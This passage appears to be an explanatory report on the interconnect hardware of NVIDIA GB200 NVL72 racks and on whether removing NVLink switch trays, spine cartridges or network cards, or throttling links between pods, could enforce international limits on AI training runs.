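# Physically disabling NVLink and switch fabrics in installed AI server racks

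## What connects the chips in an AI server rack?

An AI server rack is a cabinet that holds dozens of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for training and running AI models, and the links that let them work together on one model. NVIDIA calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), and its GB200 NVL72 puts 72 of them in a single cabinet. Most of the linking hardware is separate from the GPUs and consists of drawers of switch chips, bundles of copper cable and plug-in optical modules. An international agreement could therefore require the removal of those parts while leaving the GPUs in place, which would make the rack less useful for large training runs. No agreement has yet required this. The effect of removing a part would depend on which traffic it carries.

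### Why one model needs many chips

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a GPU works fastest on numbers in its own memory. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 has up to 13.4 terabytes (TB) of GPU memory, or about 186 gigabytes (GB) per GPU. Large models no longer fit in one GPU's memory. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 805 GB in storage. The researchers loaded it onto four GPUs of the GB300 NVL72, a related rack whose GPUs have more memory. Each GPU's share came to 217 GB, more than a GB200 GPU can hold.

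The minimum number of chips follows from a short formula, which Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, set out:

N = (P × b + M) / (η × H), rounded up

Here P is the number of parameters, b the bytes of memory per parameter, M the working memory, H the memory of one chip and η the usable fraction of it, which they set at 0.8. Their example is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they leave M out. Running the model at two bytes per parameter takes 810 GB, so it needs at least six B200 GPUs (the type in the GB200 rack) with 180 GB each. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, and so 45 GPUs, because the chips must also store a correction for each parameter and the running records used to calculate the next correction.

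Training the same model in 60 days takes far more chips than holding it in memory. Xu and colleagues calculate that it would take 8,125 B200s, enough to fill 113 racks, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed. The same method gives 18,478 for the older H100 GPU. Meta reported using more than 16,000 H100s, so the estimate is about right.

Engineers divide a model among chips in four ways, often all at once:

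- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training text. The groups pool their corrections after each step.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group a few of the model's layers. Each group passes its results to the next.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside a layer, so the chips must combine partial results again and again within every layer.
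- **Expert parallelism** applies to models made of many sub-networks, or "experts", of which each piece of text uses only a few. The experts sit on different chips, and the text travels to them and back.

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links because the chips often cannot continue until they finish exchanging data. Xu and colleagues work through one such exchange for Llama 3.1 on eight GPUs, in which each GPU sends about 470 megabytes. To finish within two milliseconds, each GPU must send 235 GB per second. A 400-gigabit network card, the kind that links GB200 racks to one another, carries 50 GB per second, so the same exchange would take more than nine milliseconds.

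Data centers therefore use two kinds of network for traffic between GPUs. A scale-up network gives a limited group of chips very fast links with short, predictable delays. In the GB200 NVL72, the scale-up network uses NVLink, NVIDIA's own link technology, and the group is the whole rack. A scale-out network uses Ethernet or the similar InfiniBand standard to join racks into a cluster of almost any size, at lower speed. The standard cluster in NVIDIA's (2025) reference architecture has eight racks and 576 GPUs, and the design extends to 128 racks and beyond. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that scale-up networks are about ten times as fast as scale-out networks, and that NVIDIA's scale-up groups have grown from 8 GPUs to 72.

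Engineers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up network and let data parallelism cross the slower one, but this is not always possible or necessary. DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model with the experts split among groups of 64 GPUs, each spanning eight servers over the ordinary cluster network.

### The GB200 NVL72 from front to back

From the front, the rack is a stack of flat metal drawers, each about 4.5 centimeters high. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk by an NVIDIA mechanical engineer, shows ten compute trays, then nine switch trays, then eight more compute trays. Power shelves sit above and below these trays, and small Ethernet switches for management are at the top. In the photographs in ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA DGX GB200 NVL72* (2024), the switch trays are easy to spot by their gold-colored pull handles.

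A compute tray holds two circuit boards, each with two GPUs and one Grace CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and feeds the GPUs. With four GPUs per tray, the rack's 18 trays hold 72. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide to the rack also lists, for each tray, four ConnectX-7 network cards, two BlueField-3 network cards and five solid-state drives. Each ConnectX-7 "card" is a chip on a small board that plugs into the main board and shares a cooling plate with the GPUs, so it is less accessible than the word suggests. All the network ports are at the front of the tray, and only the NVLink connectors face the rear.

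Each switch tray has two NVSwitch chips, which route NVLink traffic between any two GPUs, and a small computer that runs the control software. The switch trays contain no GPUs.

The spine, the power bar and the coolant pipes run up the back of the rack. The spine consists of four upright cartridges packed with copper cable, which join the compute trays to the switch trays. The trays connect to the spine, power and coolant through "blind-mate" connectors, which line up and engage as the tray slides in. NVIDIA added more than 100 pounds of steel to the frame to withstand the combined force of these many contacts, which it puts at 6,000 pounds, or about 2.7 tonnes (NVIDIA, 2024).

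Power comes from eight shelves, each with six 5.5-kilowatt units that convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. The power bar (or bus bar), a thick copper strip rated for 1,400 amperes, distributes it to the trays. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, too much for air cooling alone. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*, liquid cools the GPUs, the CPUs, the ConnectX-7 chips and the NVSwitch chips, while fans cool the rest. Removing a switch tray therefore disconnects it from both the coolant circuit and the NVLink network.

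### How fast NVLink is, and how many cables it takes

Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the 18 NVSwitch chips. Data can therefore pass between any two GPUs through a single switch chip. Each switch tray carries two of every GPU's connections.

Published speeds for these links are easy to misread because they vary in units and in whether they count one direction or both. Network engineers usually count in bits, and people who work with memory count in bytes, which are eight bits each. A lower-case b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes, so a 400 Gb/s network card moves 50 GB/s. Links also carry data both ways at once, and some authors add the two directions together. NVIDIA's usual figures of 1.8 TB/s per GPU and 130 TB/s for the rack (72 times 1.8) both do this. One way, a GPU can send 900 GB/s, though in practice it gets a little less. Zhu and colleagues measured about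 825 GB/s for a single copy on the GB300 NVL72, which has the same nominal speed.

Sources use 900 GB/s to mean two different speeds. NVIDIA's 2024 article gives it for the older H200 GPU, counting both directions, whereas *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* gives it for the B200, counting only one. The B200 is twice as fast. The NVIDIA article also describes NVLink as 36 times faster than 400 Gb/s Ethernet, but this compares a two-way figure with a one-way one. Counted the same way, NVLink is 18 times faster. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a lower ratio of 8 to 10 for scale-up against scale-out networks in general. That range fits the H100, at 450 GB/s against 50 GB/s, and a GB200 rack with the newer 800 Gb/s network cards. For a GB200 rack with the 400 Gb/s cards in NVIDIA's reference design, the ratio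 is 18.

The speed also explains the number of cables. Patel and colleagues start from a single differential pair, two wires that together carry one signal, which moves 200 Gb/s in one direction. A GPU's 900 GB/s is 7,200 Gb/s, so it needs 36 pairs to send and another 36 to receive. From the other end of the cables, each switch tray has four connectors with 144 pairs apiece, or 576. The two counts agree:

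- 72 GPUs × 72 pairs = 5,184
- 9 switch trays × 576 pairs = 5,184

The two counts have to match because every pair runs from a GPU to a switch tray. No cable in the spine connects two GPUs directly.

NVIDIA's descriptions differ on whether these cables are active, with chips that strengthen the signal, or passive, with only wire and connectors. Its 2024 article calls them active, while its hardware guide calls the spine passive. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes "direct drive" copper, which agrees with the guide. The cables are therefore probably passive, which would make the cartridge simpler to copy.

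### Why the rack uses copper, and where the optics are

The alternative to copper is optical fiber, which needs an optical transceiver at each end. Each transceiver is a pluggable module, about the size of a finger, that converts electrical signals to light and back. Fiber can run across a building, while copper at NVLink speeds reaches a few meters at best, which is one reason the trays sit so close together.

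Within a rack, copper is far cheaper than optics to buy and run. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an optical version of the GB200 NVL72's NVLink network would need 648 transceivers, each carrying 1.6 terabits per second. The 72 GPUs, at 7.2 terabits per second each, would need 324 of them, and the switches would need another 324. At 30 watts each, the transceivers would draw 19.4 kilowatts, about a sixth of the rack's power. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure, 20 kilowatts, when he presented the rack. By the SemiAnalysis estimate, the transceivers would have cost NVIDIA about $550,000 per rack, and its customers about $2.2 million at NVIDIA's usual margin. Transceivers this fast also fail more often than copper cables.

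NVLink in this rack therefore uses no optics. The transceivers are in the ports of the scale-out network, at the front of the compute trays. Patel and Nishball count 72 of these ports, one per GPU, and point out that using copper for NVLink does not reduce that number. An inspector who removed every transceiver from a GB200 NVL72 would cut its optical connections to other racks but leave all 5,184 NVLink pairs working. Removing the switch trays or the spine would disable NVLink but leave the optical connections working.

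Scale-out links can also run over copper cable to a nearby switch, which Patel and colleagues calculate would save about $32,000 per rack. They expected most operators to use optics anyway, because the compute racks have little power to spare for switches. A rule that named only optical transceivers would not cover the copper links.

### The four networks

NVLink and the scale-out network carry the traffic between GPUs. Two more networks serve the rack as a whole. The front-end network carries training data in and saved copies of the model out, and connects the rack to users and the internet. The management network lets operators monitor temperatures and power draw, restart a tray or reinstall its software, even when the tray's main processors are off.

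| Network | Other names | Connection | Speed, one way | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Scale-up | Rear of compute trays, through the spine to the switch trays | 900 GB/s per GPU | Traffic among the rack's 72 GPUs |
| Scale-out | Back-end, east-west, compute fabric | Four ConnectX-7 ports per compute tray | 50 GB/s per GPU | Traffic between GPUs in different racks |
| Front-end | North-south, storage, in-band | Two BlueField-3 cards per compute tray | Up to 25 GB/s per GPU | Training data, saved models, user and internet access |
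| Management | Out-of-band | 1 Gb/s ports on compute and switch trays | About 0.1 GB/s per port | Monitoring, restarts, control of the other networks |

Other counts of these networks are in use. NVIDIA's reference architecture has five networks on four sets of physical equipment. Storage and the "in-band" traffic of users and administrators are separate networks but share the same Ethernet equipment. NVIDIA's *Networking* guide divides the networks further, into seven.

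Whether a port serves the front-end or the scale-out network depends partly on how it is configured. Operators can switch BlueField-3 ports from Ethernet to InfiniBand, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used BlueField-3 cards for its scale-out network. In NVIDIA's reference design, the two BlueField-3 cards in a compute tray can together carry 800 Gb/s, half of what the four ConnectX-7 cards carry. Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to install much less front-end capacity, about 200 Gb/s per tray. Even so, an agreement meant to isolate racks from one another would have to cover both the front-end and scale-out ports.

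## Why would an agreement cut the links between chips instead of destroying the chips?

The chips that train AI models also run the finished ones. Destroying the chips would end large training runs, but also chatbots and other services people already use. Cutting the links between chips might stop the training and spare the services, because a large training run exchanges far more data between groups of chips than serving a model does.

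In data-parallel training, groups of chips pool their corrections to the model, called gradients, after each step. There is one gradient for each parameter, so every exchange is about as large as the model. Serving a model, or inference, needs no such exchange because each copy of the model answers questions independently. The questions and answers travel as tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up about two bytes each. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran a small test with two servers and measured about 1 GB/s between them during training and about 10 KB/s during inference.

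### From fixed sets to interconnect limits

The first proposal of this kind concerned new chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that the manufacturer would build with fast links to one another but make hard to network with any others. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 policy proposal, lists fixed sets as one way to make exported chips less useful in restricted regions. US export rules had earlier used a cruder test, the interconnect speed of each chip. Regulators dropped it in 2023 because it was too easy to get around, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the rules from the think tank CSIS.

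A restriction built into chips at the factory does nothing about chips already in data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes putting the restriction in the network equipment around the chips. An operator would divide its installed chips into pods. Chips inside a pod would keep their fast links, while special equipment would limit the traffic between pods using a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could check the setting through visits and security cameras, which would require access to the building but not to the operator's code, models or data.

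*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Five included similar limits on bandwidth (how much data a link can carry per second) or latency (how long the data takes to arrive).

### The calculation for Llama 3.1

To find a suitable limit, Scher and Thiergart used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as their example. They chose pods of 128 H100 GPUs because Meta used groups of that size, each with one copy of the model, for most of the training. A training step took about 6.2 seconds. The traffic in and out of one pod would then be:

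- **Training:** 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes = 810 GB per step. Divided by 6.2 seconds, this is 131 GB/s in each direction.
- **Inference:** 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 GPUs can read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 KB/s.

Seventeen bits can identify any token in the model's 128,000-token vocabulary. The inference figure is deliberately high because it assumes the pod does almost nothing but read. Writing answers is slower and produces about 17 KB/s. Even with the high figure, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

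A government trying to evade the limit would train in ways that send less data between pods, so Scher and Thiergart allowed for two such methods. The first, called DiLoCo, exchanges gradients less often by having each pod train alone for many steps before it shares its results. They cite a test in which a model of 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training, and another in which a model of 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with 125. The second method is to compress the gradients. One technique shrank them 117-fold without harming the result, although its developers tested it on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

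Scher and Thiergart rounded each saving to a factor of 100 and multiplied the two, an adjustment they call rough and "a large source of error". With these savings, a pod would have to send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this training about 100-fold, they suggested a limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. That is only about one and a half times what inference needs, although tokens can be compressed much further.

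The limit would seriously hinder permitted work, because a pod must load a model into memory before serving it, and loading 810 GB at 125 KB/s takes 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted equipment that could open the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the same model would load in about 16 seconds. To prevent misuse, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators first place the model on a server the inspectors trust, where the inspectors can confirm that it is approved.

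The limit also has to work against pipeline parallelism, in which pods would exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for the whole model. Scher and Thiergart imagined a developer with 128 pods and a model designed to save bandwidth by passing on only 5,000 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. A further 100-fold reduction in data would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1.

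Faster hardware needs a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 newer GPUs serving the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 MB/s, or 11 times the suggested limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 company design that nobody has yet built, allows each GB200 NVL72 rack 1 Gb/s, averaged over a minute, to leave room for images and other bulky traffic. That is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit and nearly ten times what their low-bandwidth version of Llama training would need, so the bandwidth cap alone would not slow such a run. Lucid Computing aims only to stop developers training models larger than today's biggest. For a model ten times that size, the data needed for training would not fit in one rack's memory.

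Some kinds of training consist mostly of inference, so no interconnect limit would constrain them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the results, and the attempts need little traffic between pods. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that developers may also come to use most of their computing power to generate text for later training. Interconnect limits most hinder pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

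### Why NVLink is a different target

These proposals would limit the scale-out and front-end ports and leave NVLink intact. A pod of 128 GPUs is larger than a GB200 NVL72, so all 72 of the rack's GPUs would keep their fast links to one another. Lucid Computing's design explicitly treats one rack as one pod.

The GB200 rack does, however, have more computing power than Scher and Thiergart's 128 GPUs, which were H100s. Each of its GPUs is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s. It also has more GPU memory, at 13.4 TB compared with 10.2 TB. An agreement that defined pods by computing power or memory could require operators to divide the rack, which would mean restricting NVLink.

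Removing NVLink altogether is harsher. If the scale-out and front-end links were also cut or limited, the largest group of closely connected GPUs would be the four in a compute tray. Scher and Thiergart mention pods of four chips, but as a way to stop data centers from serving very large models. Even Llama 3.1, at 810 GB, would not fit in the roughly 744 GB of GPU memory in a GB200 compute tray. Removing NVLink would therefore affect some of the services that link-cutting is supposed to spare.

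Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much training the agreement allows. Xu and colleagues estimated that training Llama 3.1 would take 8,125 B200s 60 days. A single rack of 72 would need more than 18 years, so cutting the links between racks would be enough to prevent a run of that size. A lower limit on training could require smaller groups of linked chips.

### What the draft agreement would cover

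The most detailed draft sets a much lower limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and has three thresholds:

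- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of a model that predates the agreement is banned.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is banned, apart from authorized exceptions.

The draft also requires owners to keep any "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more computing power than 16 H100s, in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates the GPU in the GB200 rack at about 2,500 trillion, so a compute tray counts as about 10 H100s and the full rack as about 182. Xu and colleagues' chip counts imply a slightly lower ratio for the standard B200, which would give 9 and 164. By either count, one tray is below the limit and the full rack is at least ten times the limit.

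Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. Scaling their figures to the GB200 gives the following times:

| Threshold | 16 H100s | One GB200 NVL72 | One compute tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 15 hours | 12 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 6 days | 4 months |
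| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 64 days | 3.2 years |

A rack with intact NVLink could thus exceed the highest threshold in about two months, even with no connection to other racks. This is the strongest reason to remove NVLink as well as the links between racks. A lone tray would need more than three years, even if its four GPUs still worked together efficiently. It also has too little memory to train a model of more than about 46 billion parameters in the usual way, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. But a tray could pass the lowest threshold in under two weeks, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring it.

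Removing NVLink would not exempt a rack from the draft's rules. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gb/s.
- They are networked to work on a task together.

Eighteen disconnected trays in one cabinet meet the first condition, and two would be enough, at about 20 H100-equivalents. The draft's examples of covered clusters include a GB200 NVL72 and a set of three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. It also forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid the rules. Even broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the coalition's technical body certifies that they have been destroyed.

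Small, scattered groups of chips are a concern because they can train together over ordinary internet connections. The original draft counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could have hidden thousands of small clusters, each just below the limit. The current text therefore also covers any cluster with more GPU memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. MIRI estimates that this forces an evader to use five times as many clusters and nearly doubles the cost. A single GB200 tray is also below the memory limit, so trays moved out of a monitored building could be used in a network of small clusters.

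Under this draft, cutting links could be a condition for using registered chips, but not a way to avoid registering them. Its Article VII allows restrictions on bandwidth and latency "between different chips, or between chips and their data center network". The first phrase is broad enough to include NVLink, although the commentary mentions only low-bandwidth network cables. If inspectors still cannot rule out prohibited training, the operator must switch the chips off.

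### Destroying, removing or throttling

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and decided against it. Destruction would lengthen what they call the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement. They estimate that a country without existing chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. But the world would lose the benefits of today's AI, and countries would lose one reason to join, which is that members may keep using their chips under supervision. They believe that inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so they doubt that the extra time is worth the loss.

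None of these proposals calls for removing NVLink from installed racks. The middle column of this comparison is therefore inferred from the hardware:

| | Destroying chips | Removing NVLink | Throttling links between pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | Only by making new chips | Reinstall the parts or fit substitutes | Change a setting or replace the limiter |
| **Main cost** | The chips and all their uses | Slower or impossible service for the largest models | Limiters, inspections and possibly some image and video services |
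| **What inspectors must check** | That the owner declared and destroyed every chip | That the parts are still missing and nothing replaces them | That the limiter works and no traffic bypasses it |

Destroying the chips would cost their owners far more than throttling the links between them. The draft puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so enough H100s to match one GB200 rack would cost about $5.7 million. With throttling, owners could keep using the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect the limiters to be cheap to develop because existing network equipment would need little change, but security and inspections could add to the cost.

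If large training runs became safe, operators could easily restore the links without buying new chips, but so could a government that abandoned the agreement. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the United States leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and conclude that a restriction meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than a change of network equipment. Removing NVLink would be more permanent only if refitting the parts took a long time or replacements were hard to get.

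Throttling is also the hardest of the three to check. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software version "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the operator's machines, which could be made to send false reports. Special hardware would be harder to fake, but inspectors would still have to find every other route out of the pod. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone connection could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

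A missing switch tray or cable is easier to verify than a speed setting. Scher and Thiergart agree that unplugging the cables between pods would work, but doubt that it would suit the long term. They prefer purpose-built equipment, which they expect to take less than two years to develop. One drawback of unplugging is that a pod needs some outside connection to receive questions and return answers, and a faster one whenever it loads a new model. Removing NVLink parts avoids this problem because NVLink carries traffic only among the rack's own GPUs, so inspectors would not have to allow regular exceptions once the parts were out.

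Switching everything off is simpler still. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. A shutdown leaves the chips undamaged but ends all use of them, and the operator can reverse it as soon as the inspectors leave.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, a hardware design firm, built a prototype in 2026 that throttles the bandwidth of each tray. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. The BlueField-3 cards in NVIDIA's racks are DPUs, so some of the necessary hardware may already be in place.

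A limiter on these cards would not be enough, because most of a tray's traffic takes other routes. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware*, the compute tray of the newer GB300 rack has one BlueField-3 card for storage and management traffic. Traffic to GPUs in other racks uses a separate board with ConnectX-8 network cards, and NVLink leaves through the back of the tray. To isolate each tray, an agreement would have to block both of these routes, leaving the BlueField-3 card as the only fast way in or out. Removing the switch trays or the spine would block NVLink. Once the ConnectX-8 route was also blocked, the limiter could control the remaining traffic.

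## What can the chips still do after each part is removed?

Removing parts from a GB200 NVL72 slows traffic between its GPUs but rarely stops it, because every compute tray has several routes in and out. The fastest route is about 7,000 times as fast as the slowest, so the effect of a removal depends mainly on the fastest route left.

### Routes inside a compute tray

The four GPUs in a compute tray have no direct NVLink connection to one another. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, all of a GPU's links go to the switch chips. Even two GPUs on the same circuit board send their NVLink traffic through the switch trays, so they lose that route if the switch trays or the spine are removed.

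The GPUs can still exchange data through the CPUs. NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) joins each Grace CPU to the two GPUs on its board. It runs across the circuit board and does not use the switch trays or the spine. Patel and colleagues put its speed at 900 GB/s counting both directions, or 450 GB/s each way. If that is the total for both GPUs, each gets 225 GB/s each way.

NVIDIA (2025) describes one use of this route in its guide to dividing the rack's GPUs into groups, or partitions. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets GPUs use part of the CPU's memory, and both GPUs on a board can reach the same part. NVIDIA warns that this breaks the isolation between two GPUs in different partitions, because the shared memory bypasses NVLink. The same feature would help the two GPUs work together in a rack without NVLink.

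Another link joins the two CPUs and so connects the two halves of the tray. Norton's 2025 slide shows six "Clinks" with a speed of about 150 GB/s, which is probably the total for all six. Patel and colleagues gave 600 GB/s in 2024, counting both directions, or 300 GB/s one way. If Norton's figure is one-way, the two differ by a factor of two. Norton's is more likely to be right for installed racks, since it comes from the manufacturer and is a year newer. By either figure, the link is at least three times as fast as a 400 Gb/s network card. But the GPUs have to share it, so by Norton's figure, two GPUs sending to the other half of the tray at once would get about 75 GB/s each.

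### Routes out of a compute tray

Without NVLink, the fastest route out of a tray is its four ConnectX-7 network cards, which provide 50 GB/s per GPU. The two BlueField-3 front-end cards add up to 25 GB/s per GPU. In Norton's diagram, the network cards connect to the CPUs, and Patel and colleagues note that the two CPUs can share the cards. Removing three of the four ConnectX-7 cards would therefore slow the tray's traffic, but the remaining card could still serve all four GPUs.

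The slowest routes are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's user guide to the rack (2025) lists four 1 Gb/s Ethernet ports on each compute tray. Three belong to management controllers, the small computers that monitor and restart the equipment. The fourth, labeled "LAN", has no cable in the standard installation, but the tray's main operating system can use it directly. An example in NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) uses this port to coordinate a test across all 72 GPUs. An inspector would therefore have to block the empty socket as well as the connected ones.

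The management ports are less convenient for moving a model's data because they do not belong to the main operating system, but they are not completely separate from it. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* acknowledges that the firmware cannot stop a privileged user on a compute tray from sending commands to the tray's management controller. It is unclear how much data someone could pass through the controller this way.

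### How long it takes to move 100 GB

The time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the route. For comparison, 100 GB is about an eighth of what a copy of Llama 3.1 405B exchanges after each step of ordinary data-parallel training. Over NVLink, the transfer would take 100 ÷ 900, or about 0.11 seconds. The same calculation for the other routes gives:

| Route | Speed, one way | Time for 100 GB |
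|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 0.11 seconds |
| Through the CPU, between GPUs on one board | Up to 450 GB/s | 0.22 seconds |
| Between the two CPUs in a tray | 150 to 300 GB/s | 0.33 to 0.67 seconds |
| One 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 2 seconds |
| One GPU's share of the front-end cards | 25 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s Ethernet port | 0.125 GB/s | 800 seconds (13 minutes) |
| 1 Mb/s interconnect limit | 0.000125 GB/s | 800,000 seconds (9 days) |

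These are best cases, in which a GPU has the route to itself and the route runs at its full rated speed. Copies through the CPUs may be slower, because software may have to write the data to the CPU's memory and then read it back. If all four GPUs in a tray each had to send 100 GB through a single 1 Gb/s port, the transfers would take 53 minutes.

Removing NVLink makes transfers between trays 18 times slower. Removing the network cards as well makes them another 400 times slower, so the cards matter more for isolating a tray.

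### Whether the GPUs start without NVLink

NVLink needs software to set it up, and most of that software runs on the switch trays. The *MNNVL User Guide* describes three main programs:

- **NVLink Subnet Manager** finds the GPUs and switch chips, gives their ports addresses and tells each switch chip where to forward data.
- **Fabric Manager** sets up the routes on the GPUs and watches for errors.
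- **NMX-Controller** lets administrators configure the network and create partitions.

Every switch tray comes with this software, but only one tray runs the controller for the whole rack. Removing all nine switch trays therefore removes both the NVLink switches and the software that manages them.

The GPUs should still run. According to NVIDIA's partition guide, when a switch tray fails in a single rack, any job using NVLink hits errors and the software marks every GPU as having no NVLink. Administrators can then still run jobs on "standalone GPUs", but not jobs that need NVLink. The guide recommends no repair for GPUs that belong to no partition and whose NVLink connections are all down.

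*Known Issues* seems to suggest that GPUs can't run jobs without working NVLink. About one GPU reset in 17,000 fails to finish and leaves NVLink in an incomplete state, and the GPU then can't run any job until it is reset again. But that GPU is stuck while joining a working network, and a rack without switch trays has no network to join. The partition guide is therefore the better evidence, although it describes a fault awaiting repair, not a rack running permanently without NVLink. Negotiators could settle the question cheaply by testing one rack.

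NVIDIA's older servers, which hold eight GPUs and the switch chips on one circuit board, are less fault-tolerant. If a switch chip fails during startup, Fabric Manager normally shuts down and every GPU program fails with a "system not ready" error, according to NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager* guide (2025). The cloud company DigitalOcean also tells customers with eight H100s that jobs using several GPUs will not start unless Fabric Manager is running (*How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*).

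Software causes these failures, not damage to the GPUs. The same NVIDIA guide describes a mode that splits each GPU into several smaller ones and does not use NVLink. It also explains that A100 servers running virtual machines can still offer single GPUs after a switch chip fails. An agreement could not rely on GPUs failing to start, because a software change might get them running.

A job that uses all four GPUs in a tray would need another way to exchange data. According to the *MNNVL User Guide*, if any of a GPU's NVLink connections is inactive, the driver cannot interact with other GPUs. But NVIDIA's communication libraries support InfiniBand, Ethernet and PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. Programs could probably use these or the CPUs' memory instead, but NVIDIA's promise of "standalone" use does not guarantee that they could.

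### Removing only some of the switch trays

Under NVIDIA's current software, removing one switch tray disables NVLink for the whole rack, even though each tray carries only two of every GPU's 18 links. The *MNNVL User Guide* requires every GPU to reach every switch chip, with all 18 links running at full speed. NVIDIA's *gRPC API*, the manual for programs that control the rack's NVLink network, includes a "missing switches" error for attempts to create a partition.

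The software does tolerate some other faults. NVIDIA also sells a version of the system that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks, with cables joining the switch trays. If some of those cables fail and there are no spares, an administrator can either keep all the GPUs running at lower speed or drop a few and keep the rest at full speed. NVIDIA does not offer these options for a missing switch tray. Even restarting only some of the switch trays can cause errors, and *Known Issues* advises operators to restart them all together.

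Removing one tray would therefore be a cheap way to disable NVLink, but only as long as the software stayed the same. Physically, each switch chip connects to all 72 GPUs. If a government could modify the control software, the remaining trays could carry:

remaining switch trays × 100 GB/s per GPU

Eight trays would give each GPU 800 GB/s. Even a single tray would provide 100 GB/s, twice as much as a GPU's network card. NVIDIA has supported something similar before in its eight-GPU A100 servers, which can keep running at five-sixths of the normal speed after one of their six switch chips fails. An agreement meant to withstand deliberate evasion would have to require the removal of all nine trays.

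### Removing the spine

Removing the whole spine has the same effect on GPU traffic as removing all nine switch trays, because every NVLink cable runs between a GPU and a switch tray. This is true even if the switch trays stay in the rack and keep their power. Their software would probably also report a fault, because it identifies the rack by a serial number stored in one of the spine's cable cartridges, and the controller goes into an error state if it finds fewer serial numbers than it expects.

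Removing only one of the four cartridges could leave most of NVLink working. The spine has 5,184 pairs of wires, so each cartridge holds 1,296 if the pairs are evenly divided. That is exactly enough for 18 GPUs, and it also matches one of the four connectors on each of the nine switch trays, at 144 pairs per connector. Judging from these counts, each cartridge most likely serves one GPU in every compute tray.

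If each of the rack's four NVLink cartridges connects a separate group of 18 GPUs, pulling one would cut off 18 GPUs and leave the other 54 with all their links. According to the partition guide, the remaining GPUs can keep using NVLink when others lose their connections. Removing one cartridge could therefore limit the rack less than removing one switch tray, so an agreement should specify removing all four cartridges.

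### Removing transceivers, cables or network cards

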